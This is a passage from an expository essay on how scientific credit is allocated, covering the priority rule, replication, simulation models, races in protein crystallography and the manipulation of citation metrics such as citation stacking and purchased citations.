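Romero's main example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, which reported that people were better at remembering words they would practise only after the memory test. This would be evidence for extrasensory perception. A leading journal published the paper after two editors and four reviewers had assessed it. Romero points out that Bem had been more careful than many psychologists and had tested more than a thousand people, so critics had trouble finding a clear mistake. Repeating the experiment is the convincing way to find out whether the effect is real, but the priority rule gives scientists little reason to do that.

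Romero also cites evidence that the problem is widespread. A large project in psychology replicated only about 39% of the published findings it tested. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11%. The studies that failed had attracted about as many citations as those that held up, so scientists had received credit whether or not their findings were reliable.

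Repeating first reports can be very valuable if they are often wrong, even though a failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. Suppose that 40% of first reports in a field are true, and that a repeat succeeds 80% of the time if the finding is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A successful repeat raises the probability that the finding is true from 40% to 91%, and a failed one lowers it to 12%. A drug company deciding whether to spend years developing a treatment would pay a lot for that information. Merton was therefore right, at least for such fields, to count confirmation among the benefits of multiple discovery.

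Strevens's assumption works better in mathematics. Once Lean had checked the Navier–Stokes proof, a second proof could add almost nothing to anyone's confidence in the theorem, although a clearer one might help people understand it. Romero limits his argument to fields that rely on controlled experiments. He accepts that the priority rule may spread people efficiently over new projects, but thinks it does badly at producing well-tested theories.

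A defender of the rule could say that a discovery is incomplete until somebody has confirmed it, and that the confirming team should get part of the credit. This would preserve the incentive to race, but the winner would no longer take all the credit. The winner may not take it all even now, since Stein (2021) found that structural biologists whose rivals publish first receive only 20% fewer citations.

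### Sharing results with rivals

Rival programmes with the same goal will usually reach it faster if they share what they learn. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), Strevens acknowledges that the priority rule gives them a powerful reason not to share, because helping a rival makes the rival more likely to win. He argues that a social contract, under which scientists agree to share because they all gain if everyone does, can overcome this incentive.

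Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that scientists often need no such contract. In his game-theoretic model, scientists who care only about maximizing their credit in many cases share their work anyway, because an intermediate result can earn some credit of its own.

The TRF case shows that sharing results can help a rival, since Burgus's report in Tucson brought Schally back into the race. Burgus spoke under NIH's threat to withdraw funding, a pressure that neither model depends on. Heesen's explanation is more convincing when the community treats an intermediate result as an achievement in itself. When almost all the credit goes to whoever takes the last step, as with a famous open problem in mathematics, scientists have more reason to withhold intermediate results, and a contract or a funder's rules may be needed to get them to share.

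### Credit must already match benefit

Even if scientists know everything they need to, findings are reliable and rivals share, the model says nothing about whether credit measures significance. Scientists in the model respond to credit, not to benefit. If the credit for solving the two problems is C₁ and C₂, scientists paid for what they add will divide themselves so that

C₁s₁′(n) = C₂s₂′(N − n)

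The planner's rule has V₁ and V₂ in place of C₁ and C₂. Scientists will follow it only if credit is proportional to benefit, which is an assumption of the model, not a result. So it would be circular to argue that credit must track significance because credit allocates scientists efficiently.

The wheat and cassava tests described earlier show what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose ten plant pathologists each have a 10% chance of developing the test they choose to work on, and each test is worth 100 to society. The wheat test would earn 200 citations and the cassava test 20. The tenth scientist on wheat adds 7.7 to the expected number of citations, while the first scientist on cassava would add only 2, so all ten work on wheat. The expected benefit to society is then 65.1, but it would be 81.9 with five scientists on each test. Every scientist has followed the incentives, but the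 community has lost a fifth of the benefit it could have had, which illustrates Bourdieu's argument about crowding.

Strevens can reply that credit needs to match benefit only roughly. In the example with prizes of 100 and 50, sending nine scientists to the larger problem instead of eight barely reduces the benefit. Small errors in credit are therefore harmless, although a tenfold error would do damage.

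He can also reply that the assumption is easier to satisfy when programmes share a goal. Whoever makes the vaccine gets the same credit, whichever approach they use, so a mistake about how much the vaccine matters does not favour one approach over another. The model is most defensible as an account of how scientists divide among approaches to a problem they have already chosen. Whether they chose the right problem depends on how credit for vaccines compares with credit for other work.

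Nobody is responsible for keeping credit in line with benefit. Strevens describes the scientific community as awarding prestige, but Rubin and Schneider argue that prestige is only the sum of many individual decisions, and that people usually credit whoever they first hear made the discovery. The economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, although James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal. Schelling went on to write a popular book. In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that quantum mechanics could not rest on a deterministic theory. Few physicists noticed, and the credit went to John Bell, who found the flaw again in 1964. Rubin and Schneider's model suggests that members of marginalized groups can lose credit in this way even if nobody is biased against them.

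These cases also weaken Strevens's argument about races. If credit goes to the first person people hear about, scientists have a reason to join programmes whose leaders are well connected, even when other programmes are more likely to succeed.

### AI tools and the range of topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, Nature, 2026) provides some evidence that scientists' incentives can conflict with spreading their effort across many topics. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. Yet AI use was associated with a fall of nearly 5% in the range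 of topics that scientists studied collectively, and with 22% less engagement between scientists. Work that used AI tended to move towards areas with plenty of data.

Scientists who adopt AI early may already be more productive or better funded, so the tools may not explain the whole difference in citations. The narrowing is also not necessarily a mistake. AI tools change the success functions by letting scientists achieve more where data are plentiful, so a planner would move some people there too. But too many may have moved, since an area with little data may matter just as much and now offers even less credit by comparison. Finding out would require knowing how much benefit another scientist would add in each area, which neither citation counts nor the number of topics can measure.

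## Races to be first in simulations and in protein crystallography

The algebraic models of Kitcher and Strevens assume well-informed scientists. Real scientists know less, and they differ in how cautious, independent and well connected they are. To study such a community, researchers often build an agent-based model, a computer program in which many simulated individuals, called agents, each follow a few simple rules without needing an overall view of the situation. They run the program many times, change one rule or number, and see what happens to the group. But the results depend entirely on the rules, and a mistake in the program can look like a finding about science.

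### Searching for significance

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon represent a research topic as a grid. Each square is one approach to the topic, with its own question, instruments and methods, and its height represents the significance of what a scientist would find there. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills. The simulated scientists start on flat ground and can see only the squares next to them.

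Weisberg and Muldoon varied the number of agents and their strategies. "Controls" ignore the other agents and try to climb. "Followers" prefer squares where others have had good results, and "mavericks" prefer squares that nobody has tried. Followers explored little of the hills and often got stuck before reaching a peak. Mavericks did far better, and adding a few to a population of followers helped the followers too. Weisberg and Muldoon took this as a reason for scientists to divide the work between the two strategies.

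In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson identify errors behind this conclusion, including mistakes in the program. If mavericks are better at searching, replacing some followers with mavericks will improve the results, so to justify a mixture one would have to show that it beats a population made up entirely of the best searchers. Alexander and colleagues also found that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy. They doubt that agents gain much by learning from one another on more rugged landscapes, where a small change of approach can turn a good result into a bad one.

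The model also leaves out credit. Its agents seek significance and can measure it exactly once they reach a square, whereas real scientists often have to guess it from what their colleagues admire.

### Why scientists chase big problems

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), by Bergstrom, Foster and Song, returns to credit as a motive. Like the simulations, it examines how individual choices produce a collective result, but it uses an economic model solved mathematically. Each scientist decides whether to work on a big problem by weighing the recognition it might bring against the value of the projects they would set aside. These selfish choices can, but don't always, spread scientists efficiently across problems.

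Bergstrom and colleagues also show that letting scientists publish partial solutions can delay the full solution by discouraging an important team from entering the race. This can happen even though others can build on each published step.

Suppose a problem has two steps, and solving both is worth 100 units of credit. Team A could do the first step in one year but would need ten more for the second. Team B would need three years for the first step and one for the second. To enter, B would have to re-equip its laboratory and give up other work worth 50 units, while A would give up work worth 30. If credit goes only to complete solutions, B can expect to win all 100 units, so it enters and solves the problem in four years. If the first step instead earns 60 units on its own, A publishes it after a year. That leaves only 40 units for B, so B stays out and A takes eleven years to finish.

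Credit for intermediate results may encourage sharing, as Heesen argues, but it also changes who works on the problem.

### Small samples and careless laboratories

Scientists who have entered a race must also decide how careful to be. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021), Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan simulate a community of scientists who make this choice by setting their sample size. They summarize the rules in *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*. Agents compete to be the first to get a statistically significant result. A larger sample gives a study more statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect), but it takes longer to collect, which increases the risk that a rival will publish first. Successful strategies spread through the population.

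The community evolves towards smaller samples, and its findings become less reliable. A standard calculation shows how much sample size can affect reliability. A study with 64 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), while one with 20 in each group has about a 34% chance. Suppose that one in five of the hypotheses scientists test is true, and that a false one gives a positive result 5% of the time. Then 80% of the positive results from the large studies are true, but only 63% of those from the small ones.

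Tiokhin and colleagues then varied the incentives. Samples shrank less when each study took longer to set up. With the same numbers as before, the small study takes less than a third as long as the large one if time depends only on the number of participants. But if every study first needs preparation that takes as long as testing 100 people per group, the small study takes about three quarters as long. Samples also shrank less when scientists got more credit for results that a rival had published first, a reform known as scoop protection.

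Large rewards for negative results, another popular reform, also backfired. They made samples smaller, because a study too small to detect anything still earned credit. A journal publishing more negative results would therefore need to check that the studies had enough statistical power.

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Smaldino and McElreath show that scientific methods can get worse without anyone deliberately lowering their standards. In their model, laboratories that put less effort into rigour publish more papers and more false findings. Laboratories with many publications are the most likely to produce new laboratories, which inherit their methods with small random changes. Effort falls over the generations, even if every scientist sincerely works as their teachers did. Replicating more studies and penalizing laboratories whose findings fail to replicate slows the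 decline but doesn't stop it.

### Network position and credit

In Rubin and Schneider's model, two agents independently make the same discovery at the same time, and the rest of the community comes to associate it with one or the other. The agents do not choose how carefully to work.

The basic community has 100 scientists, who join one at a time. Each newcomer forms four links and is more likely to link to people who already have many, so the oldest members end up with the best connections. After the double discovery, the program picks the other scientists one by one in random order, and each adopts the opinion of the nearest person in the network who already has one. A discoverer credited by at least two thirds of the community gets the prestige, and otherwise the contest is a tie. The oldest scientists win most often, because news of their discoveries spreads faster.

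Rubin and Schneider then divided the simulated community into two social groups, an established one and one that had almost no members at first but grew later. The groups had equal ability, and nobody deliberately favoured their own group when giving credit. When a member of each group made the same discovery, the established group's member won 42% of the time and the newer group's member won 17%. The rest were ties.

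They then let old scientists retire, and varied the newer group's eventual size and the strength of homophily, the tendency to form links with similar people. If the newer group grows to half the community, its disadvantage soon disappears, and for a while it has an advantage. But if it levels off at 10% and homophily is strong, its members can remain at a disadvantage indefinitely, even after the group has reached that share.

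Finally, they used the model to answer Strevens. Scientists choose between two programmes partly by looking at how often people in their own group have recently won credit in each. If *n* of the 100 scientists join the stronger programme, the chance that at least one programme succeeds is

1 − [10/(n + 10)] × [50/(150 − n)]

which is highest when *n* is 70. The simulated community starts at this split and quickly moves away from it, whatever the level of homophily.

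Rubin and Schneider measure this departure by the number of people in the wrong programme, which makes the damage look worse than it is. By their formula, the best split gives a 92.2% chance of success, and moving thirty people in either direction lowers it only to 90.9%. Their model is therefore better evidence that the priority rule can be unfair than that it prevents many discoveries.

### Races in the Protein Data Bank

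Measuring what a team loses by coming second requires finding teams that were doing the same work without knowing about each other. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found such teams in structural biology. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Most structural biologists work out the shape by X-ray crystallography. They grow the protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them, and build a model of the structure from the resulting pattern. Two teams working on the same protein are therefore trying to answer the same question by the same method.

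Journals require protein crystallographers to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publication. The archive records the date of the deposit but keeps the structure secret until its release, usually two to six months later, when the paper appears. If two teams both deposit a structure of the same protein before either is released, neither can have copied the other from the archive. The team whose structure is released first wins the race. The archive releases every structure within a year, even if the team never publishes a paper, so it also has a record of teams that lost and gave up after depositing.

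Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races in protein crystallography between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University were both studying an enzyme bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure a week earlier and had it released two months earlier. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

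Hill and Stein checked whether winners get more citations because they are better scientists, and found that adjusting for differences between winners and losers hardly changed the results. Of the winners, 28% came from the top 50 universities, compared with 22% of losers, but the two groups' structures were of nearly equal quality. Judging by the scientists' records and affiliations, Hill and Stein would have expected winners to receive only about 6% more citations than losers.

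### What the losers lose

Winning teams published 88% of the time, and losing teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish. Losing teams had about a 26% chance of appearing in one of the ten leading journals, compared with 32% for winners. They also received 21% fewer citations over five years, so the winner got 56% of the two teams' citations.

Losing teams' papers are cited less mostly because of where they are published. When both papers in a pair reached a ranked journal, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but the gap was only 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal. Top journals seem reluctant to take a paper whose result has already been published. Of the losing teams' papers that *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* did publish, 90% were already under review on the day the rival's structure came out. Papers released within a month of the winner's lost no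 citations, while those released eight months later lost about half.

In the five years after a race, scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their other work. Those early in their careers received 34% fewer and were 12% less likely to publish again in the life sciences. Differences after ten years were smaller and too uncertain to interpret.

A 56–44 split is far from winner-takes-all, but it applies only to teams that had finished. A team that hears of a rival's success halfway through may drop the project, get nothing and never appear in the archive. Teams that carried on after losing at an earlier stage took 1.4 years longer than those that had already deposited. They often added more structures or turned to the protein's function, but still received 28% fewer citations than the winners. Citations are also easier to share than some other forms of credit, since an author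 can cite both papers but a prize committee may choose only one team.

The second team's 44% share is too large on Strevens's assumptions, but on Romero's view part of it rewards an independent replication. The two teams in a race didn't know each other's answer, so their agreement is better evidence than a repeat by someone who knows what result to expect.

Reputation can matter more than being first. Hill and Stein divided teams into high and low reputation by the number of citations predicted from their records and affiliations. When a high-reputation team beat a low-reputation one, it received 65% of the pair's citations. When the low-reputation team won, it received only 46%, less than the team it had beaten. This fits both Rubin and Schneider's model, in which well-connected scientists get more credit for the same discovery, and Hill and Stein's own explanation, that busy readers use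 reputation as a sign of quality. The citation figures are not enough to tell which is right, but under either explanation being first secures less of the credit than the priority rule implies.

Scientists believe losing is much worse than it is. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then that a rival had published the same result in *Science*. The table compares their average answers with the archive's records. The "similar races" are those in which one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser learned early that it had lost.

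| | Scientists' estimate | All races | Similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

A scientist deciding whether to hurry has to consider both the chance of losing the race and the size of the loss. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about 16% of citations based on the surveyed scientists' estimates, but only about 1% based on the records of similar races. Only 9% of those invited answered the survey, and people who worry about rivals may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have counted partial overlaps that the archive doesn't record as races. Even so, the gap is so large that many scientists are probably rushing to avoid a loss they are unlikely to suffer.

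### Important structures and lower quality

Crystallographers can grade a structure without knowing who solved it or how many people cited it. In a companion study, Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, use this to find out whether competition makes the work less accurate. They combine three standard measures:

- **Resolution** is the finest detail that the X-ray data can show, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms scientists can make out individual atoms, and above 4 the positions of single atoms are meaningless.
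- **R-free** measures how badly the finished model fits about 10% of the data, which the scientist set aside while building it. A perfect model scores 0, and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
- **Ramachandran outliers** are places where the protein's backbone bends at unlikely angles, which are usually errors in the model.

Hill and Stein also estimated each structure's "potential" by predicting its citations from what scientists could know before they started, such as the species, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Potential therefore measures expected credit rather than scientific significance. The predictions explain about 18% of the variation in how papers rank by citations.

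High-potential structures, at the 90th percentile of this scale, were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile, and scientists finished them more than two months faster after collecting the X-ray data. Their quality was also 0.7 standard deviations lower, so scientists in this field tend to do less careful work on the projects that promise more credit.

Hill and Stein tested whether structures of high-potential proteins are worse because those proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. They also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to solve a wide range of structures. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to try to be first. If difficulty were the whole explanation,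 their structures of high-potential proteins should be worse by as much as other groups' are.

Structural genomics groups also produced lower-quality structures for high-potential proteins, but the drop was much smaller than for other teams, and they spent slightly longer on these proteins than on others. Hill and Stein attribute 0.4 standard deviations of the drop in quality to competition, based on the difference between the two kinds of team. They consider this estimate conservative because structural genomics groups may compete a little too. The comparison is imperfect because these groups tend to choose simpler and less studied proteins, but difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the result.

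A survey experiment supports the same conclusion. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project and randomly varied its description. Those who expected to publish in a top journal put the chance of a competitor at 72%, compared with 57% for those who expected to publish in a middling journal. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions such as repeating the key experiments. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers about rushing and checking.

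These results support the trade-off in Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation, although resolution and sample size are different kinds of quality. They also suggest that Smaldino and McElreath's mechanism is not the main one here. If careless laboratories were taking over the important projects, the gap should largely disappear among structures by the same senior scientist, but Hill and Stein found that most of it remained. Scientists seem to do rougher work on projects where they expect rivals.

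How much a structure's quality matters depends on what people use it for. A rough model may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug around it requires a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better, and roughly 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of that. Other scientists often solve the same protein again, and these later versions recover about three quarters of the lost quality. But the scientists usually have to start with new crystals, at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The estimate doesn't account for the value of having a rough structure sooner, which could be high in an epidemic.

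### Protection for scooped papers

Several journals now offer scoop protection. The editors of *PLOS Biology*, whom Hill and Stein quote, announced in 2018 that they would consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. They compared coming second to climbing Everest second, which they called "still an incredible achievement".

There are good reasons to expect scoop protection to help. In Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation, more credit for second place leads to larger samples. In the Protein Data Bank, most of the citation penalty comes from the journal where the losing paper appears, so editors can reduce it. But Tiokhin told Biocompare that scoop protection is "no panacea". Even if scientists lose nothing by coming second, they can still gain by finishing quickly because they can start the next project sooner.

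The simulation also leaves out some of the policy's limits. A team that hoped for *Science* but publishes in a less prestigious journal still loses something, so protection will have the most effect if the leading journals adopt it. Some publishers seem embarrassed by the idea. One would share its submission dates with Hill and Stein only anonymously, because it did not want public evidence that it published scooped papers. The policy can slow scientists down only if they believe it. Since they already overestimate the penalty for being scooped, telling them the real figures might do as much good as changing the rules.

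A direct test would use the archive's measures to compare the quality of structures before and after a journal introduces protection. Even if nobody slows down, protection helps because more second teams will publish. While the Leiden team's paper was under review, the team read Irvine's paper and added a comparison. The two groups had found the proteins in essentially the same position, so Irvine's result had passed an independent check without a funder having to commission one.

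## Citation counts and how they are manipulated

Hill and Stein could grade a protein structure without knowing how many people had cited it. Few fields have such an independent measure of quality, so researchers who want to know what citations track usually compare them with expert opinion. But Traag (2025) points out in a review that nobody can observe research quality directly, so if citation counts and expert opinion differ, either could be wrong.

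### What citations track

In *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) conclude that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but that there is no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society. Romero's cancer studies fit this conclusion, since their citations did not indicate which ones would fail to replicate.

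Experts are also bad at guessing which papers others will cite. Borchardt and colleagues showed people the papers in an old issue of the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and asked which were the most significant, which were the most cited, and which they would share with chemists or with a wider audience. More than 350 people answered, and their choices for "significant" and "most cited" had a correlation of 0.9, according to the team's account for LSE (2018). Respondents evidently expected significant papers to attract citations, but their choices differed from the actual counts. *The JACS Challenge* gives the examples of a paper on how to build surface coatings that repel proteins, which had 325 citations and got 4 votes, and a paper with a bearing on the origin of life, which had 59 citations and got 19. The coatings paper was useful to many chemists in their own experiments,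 which may be why they cited it so often.

The largest comparison uses the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which specialist panels score the work of British universities for originality, significance and rigour. The scores direct about £2 billion of funding a year. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall and colleagues) compared the provisional scores of 87,739 articles with their citations, adjusted for field and year. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was positive in all 34 fields, but ranged from 0.57 in chemistry to 0.02 in the weakest field, with mathematics at 0.35. Physics, biology and medicine were also near the top, the social sciences and engineering mostly in the middle, and the arts and humanities at the bottom.

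If citations and scores both followed bell curves, these correlations would mean that the more cited of two chemistry papers had the higher score about 70% of the time. This would fall to about 62% in mathematics and barely more than 50% in the field with the weakest correlation.

Even the 70% may be too high. In 11 of the 34 panels, assessors who disagreed about an article could look up its citations, so citations may have influenced some of the scores they were compared with. Each assessor also had about 370 pieces of work to score in a year, and hurried assessors may rely on the reputation of an author or a journal, which also affects citations. But hurried scoring also adds random errors, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

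### Papers that scientists cite late or stop citing

Some important papers go almost unnoticed for years. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when botanists working on heredity got similar results and found his paper. In 1890, his few citations did not reflect the importance of his work.

Papers whose citations come late do not seem common enough to change the overall relationship between citations and REF scores. When Thelwall and colleagues limited their sample to articles with at least five years of citations, instead of two, the correlations barely changed. But the comparison could easily miss a paper like Mendel's, because the panels scored articles within a few years of publication, and if a field isn't ready for a result, its experts will probably overlook it too.

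Citations can also stop because a result has become too well known. Chemists use the periodic table without citing Mendeleev, and endocrinologists gradually stopped citing the papers that established the structure of TRF. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". A count of recent citations therefore favours work that is important enough to use but not yet so familiar that authors omit the reference.

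### The journal impact factor

An evaluator who can't wait for a paper to collect citations often looks at the journal instead. The usual measure is the impact factor, which University of Helsinki's *Number of citations and impact of publications* defines as the average number of citations in one year to articles that a journal published in the previous two:

impact factor = citations this year to items from the previous two years ÷ number of those items

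If the 200 items a journal published in 2023 and 2024 received 300 citations in 2025, its 2025 impact factor is 300 ÷ 200 = 1.5.

This average is a poor measure of any one article, because a few articles usually get most of the citations. Suppose 20 of the 200 articles received ten citations each and the other 180 shared the remaining 100. Then at least 80 articles had none, though all their authors can say they published in a journal with an impact factor of 1.5.

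The impact factor began as a tool for librarians and indexers. According to Clarivate (2026), the company that now calculates it, Eugene Garfield and Irving Sher developed it to help choose journals for the Science Citation Index. Universities have since used it to evaluate their staff. Fong and Wilhite (2017), in *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, cite a survey in which scholars said that only their number of publications influenced their performance reviews more. Editors therefore need a high impact factor to attract good authors.

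An impact factor is easy to raise. If the editor of the journal in the example arranges another 100 citations, the impact factor becomes 400 ÷ 200 = 2.0, a third higher, although the articles are the same. An editor who publishes 100 articles a year can get those citations by persuading each author to add one reference.

### Editors who demand citations

Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, asked researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business whether editors had pressed them to add references. *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012) counts a request as coercive only if the editor told the author to cite the editor's own journal without saying that the manuscript had failed to credit anyone and without suggesting particular articles or authors. The Scholarly Kitchen (2012) reports that one in five of the nearly 7,000 respondents had received such a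 request. Although 86% thought the practice inappropriate, 57% said they would comply. Respondents named 175 journals, one of them 49 times.

Fong and Wilhite later surveyed eighteen disciplines and received more than 12,000 replies. Of the respondents, 14.1% said an editor had coerced them in the previous five years. The odds of coercion were about 40% higher for assistant professors, who usually still need to earn a permanent post, than for full professors. Each additional co-author lowered the odds by about 9%. Fong and Wilhite had predicted both results because they expected editors to choose authors who would find it hard to refuse, and papers with few authors who might complain.

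The differences between fields were much larger. The odds of coercion in marketing, information systems, finance and management were more than three times the average across disciplines, while in mathematics they were about a fifth of it. Respondents were more likely to name highly ranked journals, even among the top 30 in each discipline. Fong and Wilhite had expected the worst offenders to be low-ranked journals, which have little reputation to lose. Editors of good journals may be the most tempted, or the journals may have reached their rank by coercing authors. Both explanations fit the survey results.

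Only about one in nine people invited to the larger survey replied, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. Some may also have misremembered a request or blamed the wrong journal. These problems make the 14.1% uncertain, and a single complaint is weak evidence against a journal, but such errors are a weaker explanation for why so many people named the same few journals.

Some researchers adapt their references to citation measures before any editor asks them to. More than 40% of respondents agreed that if a journal had a reputation for demanding citations to itself, they would probably add some before submitting. Another 15% admitted to favouring references to high-impact journals in their grant proposals, even when they were only marginally relevant. A reader of the finished paper could hardly tell which references were added for this reason.

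### Journals that cite one another

Clarivate and its predecessor, Thomson Reuters, have long checked for journals that cite themselves too much. From 2009 a group of Brazilian editors got around the check by publishing articles containing hundreds of references to papers in one another's journals, but not to the journal each article appeared in. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, describes two of the articles, both in the medical journal *Clinics*. One was a "brief review" of 80 recent papers from other Brazilian journals. *Clinics* later retracted both as inadequate reviews with no original results.

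In June 2013 Thomson Reuters announced that it had written a program to find concentrated bursts of citations from one journal to another, which it called "citation stacking". It suspended the impact factors of 14 journals for a year, including *Clinics* and three others in the Brazilian group, on lung disease, orthopaedics and general medicine. The University of São Paulo fired Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva, the editor of *Clinics*, who had admitted to the scheme and said that some other participating journals had escaped.

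Rocha-e-Silva blamed CAPES, the agency that evaluates Brazil's graduate programmes, for relying too heavily on the impact factor. In Pesquisa FAPESP's *Punishment for citation stacking*, the director of the online library that carried the four journals called the editors' conduct regrettable "because these are quality journals". Nobody could use the inflated impact factors to compare these journals with others, but if he is right, the inflation did not mean that their research was poor.

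The number of journals punished for manipulating citations varies widely from year to year. *Journals Guilty of Citation Inflation* (Palmer, 2013) reports that Thomson Reuters left a record 66 journals off its list in 2013 for self-citation or stacking. Clarivate suppressed 33 in 2020 but only three in 2022 (Retraction Watch, 2024). It suppressed four in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. The rise in 2024 came partly from the addition of 7,200 journals, so it does not show that manipulation had become more common. Clarivate's *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation* (2026) reports that another 521 journals received their first impact factor in the June 2026 release, so their editors now have an impact factor they could try to raise.

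Clarivate suppressed 20 journals in 2025, 16 for self-citation and four for stacking. It doesn't accuse journals of wrongdoing, and some cases are hard to judge. Retraction Watch (2025) quotes the publisher of *Chemical Methodologies*, who said that 17% of the citations from another suppressed journal, *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, went to his. He attributed this to an overlap in subject and called the decision "very wrong and dangerous". The pattern alone can't show whether he is right, since two journals in a small specialty may have good reasons to cite each other.

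### Citations for sale

Individual scientists can raise their own counts without an editor's help. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues first asked staff at ten leading universities how they judge candidates. Most of those who had evaluated other scientists said they considered citations, and over 60% of those who did got the numbers from Google Scholar, a free search engine that counts references in documents it finds online. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so the percentages are rough.

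Ibrahim and colleagues then invented a scholar of fake news at a university that did not exist. They used ChatGPT to write 20 articles in the scholar's name, which cited only one another, and uploaded them to three websites where researchers post papers. Google Scholar soon credited the scholar with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, meaning that 19 papers had at least 19 citations each. The scholar became the platform's 36th most cited person on fake news. Some references were to papers that ChatGPT had never written, and Google Scholar listed those too. One website deleted the articles after two weeks, but the citations stayed.

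*Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) describes how a research group in Granada added hundreds of citations to its members' profiles in 2012 by posting documents online under the name of a non-existent author. ChatGPT makes this easier because it can produce plausible text on any subject in minutes.

Ibrahim and colleagues had also found a company that sold citations, at $300 for 50 or $500 for 100. They bought 50 for the invented scholar and gave the company ten of the articles to be cited. The citations arrived within 40 days in five papers, so each paper must have cited all ten articles. Four of the five papers were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Two of the five did not mention any of the works in their reference lists in the main text. Other papers in the journal contained similar blocks of references to at least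 ten works by one person, so the company probably had other customers.

The purchase shows that citations are for sale, but not how many scientists buy them. This trade overlaps with the business of paper mills, companies that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* reports more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill articles over the past 20 years and notes that mills often cite their own articles.

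### Which failures a correction can repair

A citation count can mislead in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. The simplest is noise, because luck and habit make a count higher or lower than the work deserves even when nobody is trying to influence it. Averaging over many papers reduces this error. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) describes a study of British music departments in which peer scores correlated at 0.80 with the citations of whole departments but only 0.46 with those of individuals.

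Differences between fields need another correction, field normalisation. Thelwall and colleagues calculated a score for each article as

score = ln(1 + citations) ÷ average of ln(1 + citations) in the same field and year

so that 1 is always the world average for the field. This makes it possible to compare a historian with a chemist. It would not help the cassava test described earlier, which would share a category with the wheat test. An evaluator could give each crop its own category, but then a paper that stands out in a trivial specialty would score as well as one that stands out in an important one. Normalisation sets the average of every field to 1, so it cannot show that one field matters more than another.

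Even when citations are a fairly good measure of quality, they overstate the quality of the most cited papers, because many of those papers were both good and lucky. If we again assume that citations and panel scores follow bell curves, a chemistry paper whose citations are 2.5 standard deviations above average would have an expected panel score only about 1.5 standard deviations above average. For a mathematics paper with equally extreme citations, the figure would be about 0.9. In the REF data, Thelwall and colleagues found no field in which all of the 25 most cited articles had the top grade. An evaluator can allow for this by expecting less of highly cited papers, but adjusting the counts won't show which papers were lucky, so somebody has to read them.

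Noise and luck affected citation counts before anyone rewarded citations, but coercion and padding are responses to the rewards, as Goodhart's law describes. Removing a journal's citations to itself eliminates the ones an editor has coerced, but it also removes honest ones, which may be a large share in a small specialty. After Clarivate suppressed three economic history journals, a 2018 post on The Scholarly Kitchen argued that the decision revealed more about Clarivate's methods than about manipulation. The correction also changes behaviour. The Brazilian editors cited one another's journals because they knew that self-citation would attract attention. The lasting remedy is to reduce the reward, for example by no longer judging graduate programmes by impact factor.

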